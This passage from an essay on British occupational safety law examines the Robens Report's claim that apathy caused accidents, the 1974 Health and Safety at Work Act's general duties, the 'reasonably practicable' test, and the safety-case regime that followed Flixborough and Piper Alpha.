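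### The critics' explanation

Neil Kinnock put the opposing case most fully when he opened a Commons debate on safety at work on 21 May 1973 (Hansard, 1973). He agreed that apathy was widespread and that the law might give grudging employers an alibi. But he said that calling the law the main cause of apathy was "like saying that the crutch has made the cripple". He argued that apathy survived because it was "a great deal cheaper than action" in the short term. Precautions slowed work and required equipment and specialist staff, while the penalties for neglect were trivial. He counted 1,330 prosecutions in 1971 against 268,000 reported accidents, or one for every 200. Employers could also insure against damages claims by injured workers.

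On this view, managers know that safety is their responsibility but neglect it because doing so is profitable. This implies nearly the opposite remedy to the one paragraph 28 suggests. More inspectors and larger fines should make firms try harder if they neglect safety because breaking the law costs them so little. But if they have learned to leave safety to the state, more inspectors may make no difference or may make things worse.

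Kinnock added that Britain already had self-regulation, since the state so rarely enforced its rules that offending firms "almost have to volunteer to be caught". He quoted R. W. Rideout, who had written in a research paper for the committee itself that the Factory Inspectorate had gone past moderate enforcement "to a stage that is not enforcement at all". Kinnock did not blame the inspectors. He called giving advice instead of prosecuting "an intelligent expedient" for an organisation so short of staff, but he thought the committee had mistaken it for a good permanent policy.

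Other speakers argued that strict law could change attitudes. Paul Rose, a Labour MP who drafted injury claims as a lawyer, thought the drink-driving law that Barbara Castle had introduced before she set up the Robens inquiry had created a social norm against driving after drinking. Edith Summerskill, a Labour peer and a doctor, told the Lords that her heart sank when she read the word "apathy". She recalled that better-off people had once blamed malnutrition and slums on the apathy of the working classes. Conditions improved, she said, when Parliament introduced school medical inspections, school meals and health insurance, and the authorities enforced the new laws. She was most worried about apathy in government departments, which knew that there were too few inspectors and did not appoint more.

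These examples show that people can become more responsible under a stricter law, which is evidence against the view that law generally makes them less responsible. They are less relevant to the committee's own case, because a drunk driver faces a personal penalty for one simple act, whereas safety in a factory depends on hundreds of decisions by many people, few of whom a court would ever punish.

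Lawyers and academics also criticised the report. Anthony Woolf titled his 1973 article about it in the *Industrial Law Journal* "The Wrong Approach", and Sirrs counts him among the writers who objected to the emphasis on apathy. Robert Baldwin, in *Rules and Government* (1995), thought that the committee's desire for cooperation between employers and workers had given it a distorted, almost "starry-eyed" view of rules and enforcement. The evidence on prosecutions gives this criticism some support, because the committee knew how often firms broke the law after generations of friendly persuasion and still relied mainly on persuasion.

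Nichols and Armstrong blamed the pressure to keep up production in *Safety or Profit* (1973). This pressure can cause accidents without anyone deciding that a fine is worth paying. For example, a supervisor with a target to meet lets a worker clear a blockage without stopping the machine, and the worker agrees because stopping would put them both behind. If the worker loses a finger, an investigator may well call him careless, even though both men were concentrating on output.

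The Labour MP Sydney Bidwell, who had taught trade unionists about safety, told the Commons in the 1973 debate recorded in Hansard that workers and managers sometimes removed safety devices from dangerous machines because they thought this would increase production. He described it as "very much a two-way traffic". This does not look much like apathy, since an indifferent manager might fail to fit a guard, but removing one takes deliberate effort.

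Pressure to produce can also explain accidents that weak enforcement cannot. If only one in six common accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation, prosecuting every breach would not have directly prevented most of them. This gave the committee a strong reply to anyone who simply wanted stricter enforcement of the existing rules, but a weaker one to Nichols and Armstrong, because a rushed worker can fall or drop a load without breaking any regulation.

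Managers could also be at fault without breaking a specific rule. Kinnock told the Commons that between 1967 and 1971 managements were solely to blame for one accident in three and partly to blame for three in four. Rose cited the Public Interest Research Centre for what looks like the same one-in-three figure, but said it referred to fatal accidents. Either way, if management was at fault in so many accidents and so few involved a breach of a specific rule, the law did not cover a good deal of bad management. That supports both the committee's wish for broader duties on employers and the critics' complaint that talk of carelessness excused employers.

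### Whether employers and workers want the same thing

The argument about apathy rested on a disputed view of employers' and workers' interests. The Robens Report claims that there is "a greater natural identity of interest" between the two over safety than over most other matters, and "no legitimate scope for 'bargaining'" about it (66). If this is right, firms mainly need to notice the problem and organise themselves to deal with it. Self-regulation is then a reasonable hope, since nobody has to act against his own interests.

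Patrick Kinnersly, in *The Hazards of Work* (1973), called the idea "a dangerous myth". He thought it went together with the fiction that carelessness causes most accidents and that everyone could therefore prevent them by cooperating. A machine guard that slows production illustrates his objection. The employer pays for the guard and loses output, while the worker risks losing a hand without it. Both want to avoid an accident, but they may disagree about how much to spend on preventing one.

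The committee's claim was more modest than Kinnersly's reply suggests. It said that interests over safety were closer than in most other matters, which is probably true compared with pay. But the committee recognised that they could diverge. It wanted legislation on industrial noise because "cost and competition factors" made it unlikely that a voluntary code would work quickly enough, in a passage Lord Avebury read to the Lords, recorded in Hansard. It also noted that a firm might hold back from improving safety for fear of giving its competitors an advantage (77). Such a firm may know the danger well, and need some assurance that its competitors will have to spend the money too.

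The committee treated noise as a special case, but it is hard to see why. Guards, ventilation and training also cost money, and firms competed on price in most industries. If cost could stop employers from protecting their workers' hearing, it could presumably stop them from taking other safety precautions too.

Workers did not always put safety first either. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, Michael McNair-Wilson, a Conservative, described a television programme about a bulldozer driver who worked in noise that was safe for only 15 minutes a day. The driver responded, "So long as the money is good, I do not care." Kinnock remembered a fellow worker who told him that losing a little finger had paid for a family holiday in Italy. People evidently did bargain over safety, whether or not the committee thought it legitimate. These stories also complicate the critics' case, because a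 worker who values the money more than his hearing may not report the danger even if an inspector is available.

### The committee's reply and why so many people accepted it

The Robens Report anticipated the demand for strict enforcement and called it "misconceived" (208). The committee repeated that there were too many workplaces to supervise, and argued that most offences came from oversight, ignorance, poor supervision or inefficiency, which criminal courts were badly suited to deal with (261). It said courts dealt mainly with what had already happened, while the real need was to cure the weaknesses that caused accidents (255).

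The committee asked for a more discriminating approach, "constructive where appropriate, rigorous where necessary" (254), and denied that it wanted to be lenient. Prosecutors would concentrate on flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury, and the courts could impose much larger fines. For other offences, inspectors would gain new powers to order improvements without going to court first.

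This is a good answer to anyone who wanted to prosecute every breach, but a less convincing one to Kinnock, who wanted to make neglect expensive. A fine comes after the offence, but the fear of one can make other firms act beforehand, and the committee itself reported that inspectors valued the threat of prosecution (260). The shortage of inspectors was also partly a choice. Kinnock said that just over 1,000 inspectors covered 1¼ million establishments, or about 1,250 each, and he wanted four or five times as many. The junior employment minister, Dudley Smith, replied that the number of factory inspectors had grown by more than half in ten years and that the new authority could ask for more, but he did not promise any.

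It was not entirely clear how much law the committee wanted to remove. According to Hansard, Reg Prentice, who spoke for the Labour front bench, told the Commons that he had discussed the report with many people, including committee members, and that no two of them agreed on certain points. He welcomed self-regulation as an addition to the law but opposed it as a replacement.

Bryan Harvey, by then the Chief Inspector of Factories, seemed to agree with both sides. Kinnock quoted Harvey as writing in his report for 1971 that the greatest obstacle to progress was perhaps "the sheer indifference of some companies to the safety of their workers", which is very close to what the committee meant by apathy. But Harvey also warned that, unless industry did much more to control its hazards, his inspectors would have to make greater use of their power to have dangerous plants closed. One could therefore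 accept the committee's description of industry and still conclude that industry needed more pressure from the state.

Sirrs gives good reasons to think the committee's diagnosis was highly convincing at the time, though he does not try to settle whether it was right. Reported accidents had been rising under the old system, and inspectors had come to believe that most of the remaining ones arose from behaviour and poor management. Britain was also worried about falling behind its competitors, and it lost about ten times as many working days to accidents as to strikes. Better management seemed likely to improve both safety and productivity. Robens had just served on a royal commission that proposed that the law should support voluntary arrangements between employers and unions, so the same approach to safety would have seemed natural to him.

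All this explains why sensible people believed the diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that the diagnosis was true. Even the TUC had accepted in 1962 that legislation alone could not always prevent accidents and that workers needed education in safety. Victor Feather praised the report as an important step forward, despite the TUC's objections to parts of it. In February 1973 the TUC and the CBI wrote jointly to the Employment Secretary, urging him to legislate as soon as possible. Sirrs finds no sign that the critics had much influence on the Act that followed.

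## How the 1974 Act placed goal-setting duties on employers

The Conservative government published a Bill based on the report in January 1974 and lost an election a month later. Labour introduced its own version, which became law on 31 July as the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act followed the committee's plan in most respects. Where it differed, it usually gave the proposals more legal force than the committee had asked for.

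### The general duties

The Robens committee wanted the Act to begin by stating everyone's basic responsibilities. Employers should have to provide a safe working system, including safe premises and equipment, competent staff and proper supervision. Employees should have to follow the safety rules and take care of themselves and others (129). Some legal experts objected that this would only write down a common-law duty that everybody knew. The committee replied that few people outside the legal profession knew the common law (132).

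The statement was meant to "establish clearly in the minds of all concerned" that those who controlled the work were always responsible for safety, whether or not a specific regulation applied (130). If managers had learned from the old law to leave safety to the state, they might learn from a better one to take responsibility for it themselves. The statement would also help inspectors, who had no authority to go beyond the detailed rules (131).

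Section 2 of the 1974 Act makes every employer responsible for the health, safety and welfare of its workers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty includes safe machinery and systems of work, safe handling of materials, and the necessary training and supervision. An employer could therefore be committing a crime if a foreman never showed his recruits how to lift a load, even though this might have broken no specific rule under the old law.

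Section 3 extends the duty to people the firm does not employ. The Robens Report describes a laundry owner who moved a defective spin-dryer to a self-service launderette after a factory inspector pointed out the fault. The launderette had no staff, so it fell outside the safety Acts. The machine later injured two children very seriously (289). The committee proposed a power to make regulations protecting the public (291). Parliament put a general duty in the Act itself, so the owner would now be responsible for the children's safety without any regulation about launderettes.

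The Act also placed duties on firms that design, make, import or supply equipment and substances for use at work. As originally passed, section 6 required them to make sure their products were safe when properly used, and to carry out or arrange the necessary testing. Designers and manufacturers also had to arrange any research needed to discover and reduce risks. They did not have to repeat other people's tests if it was reasonable to rely on the results.

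Criminal sanctions support these general duties, as Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality*. The Act therefore allowed prosecutors to bring charges even where no specific rule covered the danger.

### Regulations and codes of practice

A general duty does not tell managers what specific steps to take. The committee accepted that vague law creates uncertainty, but it also thought that regulations prescribing exact methods soon went out of date. It therefore proposed putting the objective in the regulation and the method in a separate document that officials could easily revise (138). The Robens Report gave the Asbestos Regulations 1969 as an example. They required firms to protect workers from dangerous amounts of dust, and the Factory Inspectorate published a technical note with the figures it would use to interpret this requirement (139).

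The committee preferred to avoid regulations where a code of practice would do. Codes were quicker to write and revise, and they could set standards above a legal minimum. The committee said ministers should make a regulation only after they had fully explored a code and found it inadequate (147). The choice between a code and a regulation would depend partly on whether anyone could describe the problem and its solution precisely, and whether either was likely to change (146). By this test, a regulation on power press guards could still make sense.

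Critics worried that codes would weaken the law because inspectors could not enforce them directly. The committee denied that it was "advocating a slacker approach" (148) and proposed that tribunals take approved codes into account when employers challenged an inspector's instructions (275).

The Act gave codes a much stronger role. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, a firm does not commit an offence merely by ignoring an approved code, but the code can count against it in a criminal trial. Suppose a code recommends a certain type of extractor hood for a dusty process, and a firm without one is tried for failing to protect its workers from the dust. If the prosecution proves that the firm ignored the code, the court must treat that failure as proved unless it is satisfied that the firm met its duty in some other way.

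A firm can therefore follow the code or use its own method and be ready to defend it. This keeps some of the certainty of a prescriptive rule without banning better methods. However, many firms will sensibly treat the code as a rule, because following it is safer in court.

Section 1 of the 1974 Act provides for new regulations and codes to replace the old rules progressively, and requires the new system to "maintain or improve" the standards those rules had set. The government therefore could not simply discard the old rules, and for years firms had to comply with both the general duties and much of the old law. This meant that the Act did not quickly reduce the volume of law, which the Robens Report had blamed for apathy.

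### What "reasonably practicable" means

The general duties depend on the phrase "reasonably practicable". The leading interpretation of this phrase comes from a coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Part of the side of an underground road had collapsed, killing a miner named Edwards. The law required the Coal Board to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because some roads were more dangerous than others and the Board had not shown that supporting this one would have cost too much.

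Lord Justice Asquith explained that the mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice "in money, time or trouble" that a precaution required. The owner could omit the precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. He added that the owner had to make this calculation before the accident.

The law therefore gives safety more weight than the burden of achieving it. East Devon District Council's *Health and safety overview* tells firms to balance the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of reducing it. A manager who took this to mean giving both equal weight would spend too little, because the law can require a precaution that costs more than its estimated benefit.

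Suppose five people work beside a dangerous process, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from it in any year, which is about twice the average death rate in factories in the 1960s. If the process runs for 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01, which is an average of one death for every hundred such workplaces.

The next step is to put a value on preventing a death. British government departments have recently used figures of roughly £2 million, based on estimates of what people will pay to reduce small risks. The figure is not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Multiplying £2 million by 0.01 gives £20,000, the estimated benefit of removing the risk completely.

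Finally, a disproportion factor accounts for the law's weighting in favour of safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has never fixed a single number. Its guidance cites evidence from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. The table shows the most the firm would have to spend under different factors. A factor of 1 would be an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which is less than the law demands.

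| Effect of the precaution | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all the risk | £20,000 | £60,000 | £200,000 |
| Removes half the risk | £10,000 | £30,000 | £100,000 |

With a factor of 3, the firm should buy a £50,000 system that removes all the risk. But suppose a £5,000 barrier would remove four-fifths of it. The remaining risk would be valued at £4,000, or £12,000 after applying the factor, and the firm could argue that spending another £45,000 on the full system was grossly disproportionate. The answer depends on which alternatives the firm considers, so it has to look for several.

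The calculation leaves out injuries and illness, and including them would usually justify spending more. It also makes the law look more mathematical than it is. Courts seldom decide cases by multiplying figures like these, and HSE usually starts by asking whether a firm has followed established good practice. Few small workshops could estimate a 1 in 10,000 risk.

Experience would not help employers much. If the estimate above is correct, the chance that nobody will die from the process in 20 years is 99 per cent. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 90 per cent. A manager who has seen no deaths in 20 years cannot tell from that record whether his process is fairly safe or very dangerous. The committee described this problem when it said that serious accidents were rare in any one person's experience. Firms that assess their own risks still need data from many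 other workplaces, which an inspectorate or trade body is much better placed to collect.

### The contrast with a fixed rule

Section 14 of the Factories Act 1961, the old rule about fencing dangerous machinery, did not require employers to weigh the cost of a guard against the risk. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), which concerned an earlier version of the rule, the House of Lords held that a factory had to fence a grinding wheel securely even if this made the wheel unusable. If a secure guard cost £100,000, the firm had to buy it or stop using the machine.

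For the danger it covered, the rule was much stricter than the new general duty, but it did not cover many others. It did not require a firm to stop fragments from flying out, train the operator or arrange the work so that nobody needed to go near the wheel. The general duty covers all these measures where they are reasonably practicable.

The new duty also makes it easier for the firm to deceive itself. If the firm in the example estimated the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, the most it would have to spend, using a factor of 3, would fall from £60,000 to £6,000. An inspector may need considerable expertise to spot a wrong estimate, whereas a missing guard is obvious.

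Britain kept specific rules about machinery. When the government replaced section 14 in the 1990s, the new regulations still required firms to keep people away from dangerous parts, and ranked the methods of protection, starting with fixed guards. Firms could use a lower-ranked method only where the better one was not "practicable", a stricter test than "reasonably practicable" that leaves little room for arguments about cost. This fits the committee's view that rules are useful when both the danger and the solution are well understood.

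### Why the accused has to prove that no more was practicable

In criminal cases the prosecution normally has to prove every element of the offence. If that applied to the general duties, prosecutors would have to show that a firm could have taken some further precaution at a reasonable cost. This would often be difficult, because the firm knows much more than they do about its own machinery, processes and finances.

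Section 40 of the 1974 Act requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The House of Lords explained how this works in *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed the death of a farm worker whose dumper truck had overturned. The prosecution had to show that the employer had failed to ensure his safety, but did not have to identify exactly what the employer should have done differently. The employer then had to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the prosecution has to meet.

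This makes a broad duty enforceable, because a firm cannot escape conviction simply by showing that no rule specified what it should do. It also gives the firm a reason to study its own risks. A manager who has compared several precautions and recorded why he rejected the most expensive ones can show that record to the court. Without that work, he would have to prepare his defence after somebody had been hurt, and might find only then that a cheap precaution had been available.

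Some people thought the section unfair. In February 1975 the MP Trevor Skeet asked the government to put the burden of proof back on the prosecution. Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, refused, saying that defendants "will already have considered" what was practicable, since this was part of their statutory duty (Hansard, 1975). His answer describes how firms were meant to behave under the Act, but it does not show that they did.

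Section 40 also matters only if a firm thinks it might end up in court. In 1970 factory inspectors prosecuted about one offence for every hundred visits. If prosecution remained that rare, a manager who did nothing would still have a good chance of avoiding it, whichever side had the burden of proof. The section therefore works best alongside the enforcement that the report's critics wanted.

### Notices and the responsibility of directors

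Inspectors could already ask a court to order improvements, but they hardly ever did. The committee proposed to let them issue orders themselves (269). Under section 21 of the 1974 Act, an inspector who believes that somebody is breaking safety law can serve an improvement notice, which identifies the breach and sets a deadline for fixing it. Under section 22, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice to stop work that risks serious injury, with immediate effect if the danger is imminent. Employers can appeal to a tribunal.

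The Act gave inspectors more power to stop work than the committee had proposed. The Robens Report recommended that inspectors give employers time to fix most problems, and get a court order if the employers did not fix them (276). A prohibition would take effect at once only in cases of imminent danger (277). Under the Act, an inspector's notice has legal force without a court order, and ignoring it is an offence.

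Notices are particularly useful with a general duty, because they can turn it into a specific instruction for one workplace. The state can tell a single firm to improve its ventilation by June instead of drafting a regulation for every factory in the country. This returns some of the thinking to the inspector, and a lazy firm might decide to do nothing until a notice arrives. But waiting is risky because, as HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices* reminds inspectors, the facts behind a notice may also lead to a prosecution.

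The committee also wanted the law to make very clear that individual directors and managers could be prosecuted (264). Section 37 of the Act makes them guilty along with the company if it commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Including neglect matters because an apathetic director usually fails to ask about dangers rather than consenting to them. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* adds that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they remain ignorant of the relevant circumstances.

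Parliament followed the committee less closely on what inspectors were for. The committee had wanted advice to be "the leading edge" of their work (211). The Act gave a new Health and Safety Commission, on which employers and unions were represented, the task of encouraging and advising industry. But section 18 of the Act also required HSE to make "adequate arrangements for the enforcement" of the law. It did not put advice first, so the balance between the two was left to the new bodies and their budgets. (The Commission and HSE merged in 2008.)

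### Written policies and safety representatives

The Robens Report looked for "small pressures in the right direction" that would bring ordinary firms closer to the best ones (72). One it suggested was a legal duty for firms with ten or more workers to write down a safety policy (74). Writing the policy would force managers to decide who was responsible for what, and employees could then check whether the arrangements existed. Section 2(3) of the 1974 Act applied this duty to all employers except those exempted by ministers, who exempted only firms with fewer than five employees.

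The committee also proposed a duty to consult the workforce, which it kept general because it thought compulsory safety representatives and committees might be "rather too rigid" (69). It admitted that inspectors could not enforce this duty "in any strict sense", because a lack of proper consultation would be hard to prove (71).

As passed, the 1974 Act allowed regulations to provide for two kinds of safety representative, some appointed by recognised trade unions and others elected by employees. Employers had to consult whichever representatives there were. In 1975 Parliament repealed the provision for elected representatives, leaving only those appointed by unions.

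The government made the detailed regulations in 1977, and they took effect in October 1978. The regulations allowed union representatives to investigate hazards and complaints and to inspect the workplace, normally every three months. If two representatives asked for a safety committee, the employer had to set one up.

This was stronger but narrower than the committee's proposal. A representative with a legal right to inspect could challenge an employer who had no interest in consultation, and could do so far more often than a state inspector. But the arrangement did not cover workers without a recognised union, although the committee had wanted all employers to consult their staff. The government did not extend the duty to consult to these workers until 1996, after the European Court of Justice had criticised similar gaps in British law on redundancies and business transfers.

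### Written risk assessment and the European challenge

The 1974 Act did not expressly require every employer to assess risks in writing, although the general duties were hard to meet without some kind of assessment. A European directive of 1989 made risk assessment an explicit duty, which Britain put into law through the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations, in effect from 1993. Employers must assess the risks to their workers and to other people the work affects, and those with five or more employees must record the significant findings.

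This fits the committee's idea of self-regulation, since the firm has to look for its own hazards instead of waiting for an inspector to find them. But it also makes self-regulation compulsory and tells firms how to begin. By the 1990s, the state no longer relied on a general duty to make managers think about safety.

The European Commission also challenged the words "reasonably practicable" under a directive that required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". The directive allowed exceptions only for unusual, unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that Britain had added a wider exception, because an employer could avoid liability by showing that a precaution cost too much. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not require employers to be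 liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording breached the directive.

The Court decided only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, not that weighing costs against risks was the best way to protect workers. British employers kept their defence but still had to prove it.

### Whether general duties burden small firms

Goal-setting duties suit a chemical company with its own engineers better than a joiner with four employees. The joiner may not know what a court would consider reasonably practicable, and may well prefer a short list of things to buy and do. When regulators write a prescriptive rule, they work out the answer once for thousands of small firms, whereas under a general duty each firm may have to work it out itself or pay a consultant.

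East Devon District Council tells firms that the law requires only what "good management and common sense" would lead them to do anyway. That is somewhat reassuring to a manager who already understands his risks, but it does not help one who has never heard that wood dust can cause cancer.

Codes of practice answer the objection better, because a small firm can follow one without doing its own analysis. If the code is good, the firm's workers will be just as safe. But the firm is then following outside instructions again, which the committee thought had made managers passive. It may be unrealistic to expect every small employer to become an expert in safety, and a clear code that people follow is probably worth more than a duty they do not understand.

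Paperwork is harder to defend, because a firm can buy a standard risk assessment, put its name at the top and leave it in a drawer. Its manager may then believe that safety has been dealt with, just as the old factory manager could once he had fenced his machines. The document might even help to sustain apathy, because it looks like evidence that somebody has thought about the danger. The law requires an assessment to be "suitable and sufficient", but somebody has to read it to find out whether it is.

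Governments have tried to reduce the burden where the risks are low. Lord Young's *Common Sense, Common Safety* (2010) recommended simpler assessments for offices, shops and classrooms. Ragnar Löfstedt's *Reclaiming Health and Safety for All* (2011) proposed exempting self-employed people whose work posed no potential risk to others. Parliament acted on this in 2015, and section 3 of the 1974 Act now covers self-employed people only if regulations list their type of work. Small employers got no such exemption from the general duties. They can consider cost when choosing precautions, but lack of money is not a defence.

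## Why the most dangerous sites kept licensing and prior checks

The Robens committee wanted to keep and extend licensing for the most dangerous sites. It saw that general duties alone may be too weak for a site such as a chemical works beside a housing estate. A firm that has only general duties can start work without anyone's permission, and if it has misjudged the risk, people may not find out until the plant explodes.

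The committee warned that too much licensing might lead people to think the authorities were responsible for safety, so it wanted ministers to use licences "very selectively" (282). It mainly had in mind high-hazard installations, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, and particularly hazardous work, such as demolition. The Robens Report also proposes powers to require qualifications for certain jobs, such as driving a crane, and advance approval for new types of installation that handle explosive or flammable substances (321).

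### Neighbours, disasters and inspectors' time

Most safety law in 1972 protected only people at work. The committee wrote that the system seemed to have "some invisible ring-fence" around it, with the public outside (284). In 1964 the jib of a crane at Brent Cross in London collapsed onto a passing coach and killed seven passengers. The official investigation suggested extending the Factories Act to cover the public, but ministers did not act. The inspectorates generally argued that a firm that followed the rules for its workers would automatically protect everyone else, but the committee did not find this "entirely convincing" (287).

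The committee's argument for self-regulation was also weaker where outsiders were at risk. The committee relied on managers and workers to cooperate because it thought they had much the same interest in safety. People who lived beside a gas depot took no part in this cooperation and often did not know what the depot held. If the firm neglected them, only the state was likely to act on their behalf.

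The committee also worried about how large an accident could be. Over the previous two decades, firms had begun to store far larger quantities of explosive, flammable and toxic substances, often thousands of tons in one place. At Feyzin in France, propane escaped from a storage sphere and caught fire on a road 100 yards away. The explosions that followed killed 15 people, by the committee's count. In September 1970, while the committee was sitting, a fire at a gas depot in a built-up part of London threw burning containers onto nearby houses (298).

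A firm can learn from minor accidents because they happen often, but it cannot learn this way from a disaster that may happen once in a century and destroy the works. A prosecution afterwards comes too late to protect the neighbours, and the firm may not survive to pay the fine. Checking such a site before it opens therefore makes sense, even if the same check would waste time at a furniture factory.

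The wrong people often carried out the existing checks. The Home Office's inspectors closely watched quite small explosives factories, while a huge petroleum installation might get its licence from a tiny local authority that could not recruit anyone qualified to judge it (320). Some equally dangerous substances needed no licence (319). Councils could refuse planning permission, but a firm often did not need it to enlarge its stores or replace a harmless process with a hazardous one (300). Councils might also hesitate to restrict a large employer that supported the local economy and understood the technical questions far better than they did (302).

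The committee proposed a specialist unit within the central inspectorate to enforce direct controls on any operation that could endanger the public on a large scale (309). The unit would bring together the explosives inspectors and the Factory Inspectorate's chemical specialists (310). Councils would have to consult the central authority whenever they were unsure whether a planned development was safe (305).

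This plan was closely connected to the committee's wish to cut routine visits to ordinary workplaces, which would free inspectors for areas where controls might need tightening (318). A government that cut those visits without strengthening control of the most dangerous sites would follow only half of the committee's advice.

For toxic chemicals, the committee looked for something between a licence and no check at all. The Medical Research Council wanted a system like the compulsory screening of new medicines, while others thought the manufacturers' own testing was the best guarantee of safety. The committee considered a comprehensive licensing system unworkable, but it thought manufacturers could notify the authority of each new substance, since probably only about 30 a year reached industrial use (329). Experts would then investigate the doubtful ones. Notification would not relieve the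 manufacturer of any legal obligations (332), so the committee evidently believed the state could look at a product in advance and still hold its maker responsible.

### Flixborough and the first safety reports

On 1 June 1974, two months before the new Act became law, a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire exploded after a badly designed modification failed and released tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36 on the site, and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) counts another 53 casualties outside it. The court of inquiry found that the site held over 400,000 gallons of flammable liquids, although the local authority's licences covered only about 8,500 gallons of naphtha and petrol. The Robens committee had described this kind of gap two years earlier.

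HSE responded by appointing a panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. In 1976 the panel proposed that operators identify their dangerous sites to the authorities, assess and control the hazards, and prepare in case the controls failed. It also proposed that planners keep housing away from the sites and that emergency plans cover the surrounding area.

In 1979 the panel recommended what it called "supervised self-regulation", as the Scottish judge Cullen recounted in his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996). It did not want a strongly interventionist licensing scheme because it thought such schemes tended to shift responsibility away from the operator and discourage innovation. The Robens committee had given a milder version of this warning.

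Much of this became law in 1984, after an escape of toxic chemicals at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. New regulations required operators with large quantities of dangerous substances to submit a written report to HSE, showing that they had identified how a major accident could happen and had adequate controls. HSE could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied, but it did not formally approve the reports, so operators did not receive anything resembling a certificate of safety.

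The reports were an early form of safety case, a document in which a duty holder argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants already had to write safety cases as a condition of their licences, but offshore oil companies did not have to until after the Piper Alpha disaster.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform run by the American company Occidental. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers restarted a pump that the day shift had shut down for maintenance, not knowing that a safety valve was missing from its relief line. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded. The fires that followed killed 165 people from the platform and two rescuers, and 61 of those on board survived.

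Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. The night shift should have learned about the missing valve through the platform's permit-to-work system. Vielvoye (1990), who summarised the findings for the oil industry, writes that managers had assumed the system was working because nobody reported problems with it. Workers had switched the diesel fire pumps to manual operation during diving work, despite a recommendation to change this practice. Even with the pumps running, scale would have blocked many of the nozzles meant to spray water on a fire.

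According to The Chemical Engineer, consultants warned the managers in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. An internal report in 1988 warned that a large fire could destroy the platform's structural integrity within 10 to 15 minutes. This fits the Robens committee's idea of apathy well, particularly its point that people who have never experienced a disaster find it hard to take the danger seriously.

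Cullen also strongly criticised the Department of Energy, which inspected the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. He called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". They had missed faults that were easy to find. He partly blamed a persistent shortage of inspectors and poor guidance, but he also doubted that inspections of this type could ever show how well a company managed safety. The inspectors did find some faults, and Hansard (1990) records that Occidental had been guilty of offences over several of them.

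Cullen thought many of the detailed offshore rules were too restrictive because they imposed particular solutions. Technology had overtaken some of them, and operators might put compliance ahead of safety more generally. The Robens committee had made a similar complaint about prescriptive rules. But the Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore safety and developing Britain's oil and gas. *Piper Alpha* (Scott and Bunn, 2018) gives this conflict of interest as the reason for moving safety to HSE. An academic writing in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* (1993) thought the oil companies had run the industry "virtually on their own terms". Occidental's managers may have been complacent because the rules were too detailed or, just as plausibly, because the regulator was weak.

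The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. In a Commons debate in March 1991, the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, said that they drew on the Robens committee's conclusions and that operators would remain responsible for managing safety (Hansard (1991)). The regulator would probe the operators' assessments, audit their monitoring and test the results. But operators would need HSE's formal acceptance of their safety cases before they could run an installation, a stricter condition than for chemical sites on land. Cullen also wanted detailed rules in some areas. Before he reported, the government had already ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to the pipelines serving their platforms, whatever the cost.

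### How a safety case works

The operator writes the safety case because it knows the installation best and will be running it. It first works out how a major accident, such as a gas leak near the living quarters, could happen, then estimates how likely and how serious it would be. It chooses precautions and sets standards for them, such as how quickly a valve must close. It also describes who manages each precaution and how the company will find out if one fails. Wilkinson adds that workers should help write the case, because they know what really happens on the installation.

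Many of the dead on Piper Alpha had waited in the living quarters until the smoke killed them, so Cullen wanted each platform to have a temporary refuge where people could shelter while they decided whether to leave. In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, Pape (1992) explained the standard that HSE first proposed. The refuge should protect people for at least an hour, and the chance of its failing within that time should generally be below 1 in 1,000 a year. If 200 installations only just met this standard, one refuge would fail about every five years, so operators also had to make the risk as low as was reasonably practicable. Pape warned them not to treat the figures as precise.

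HSE specialists in the relevant technology and in management then read the case, challenge its assumptions and ask for supporting evidence. They may visit the installation before deciding, particularly if it is new, or do most of the physical checking later. Wilkinson writes that inspectors often find differences between the document and the installation. Some well-run sites submit poor cases, while some poorly run ones submit cases that are too favourable.

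If the examination goes well, HSE accepts the case. Under the draft regulations that Pape quotes, this means telling the operator that HSE is "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". HSE is judging the operator's argument and does not guarantee that the platform is safe or that the operator will do what it has promised. But the operator cannot lawfully run the installation without HSE's acceptance.

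The accepted case then binds the operator. If a company writes in its case that it will test its fire pumps every week and then stops, a court can convict it even if no regulation mentions weekly tests. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". The company has in effect written its own prescriptive rule, which should suit its platform better than one officials wrote for every platform in the North Sea. Inspectors can use the case to decide what to check, and the operator has to update it when circumstances change.

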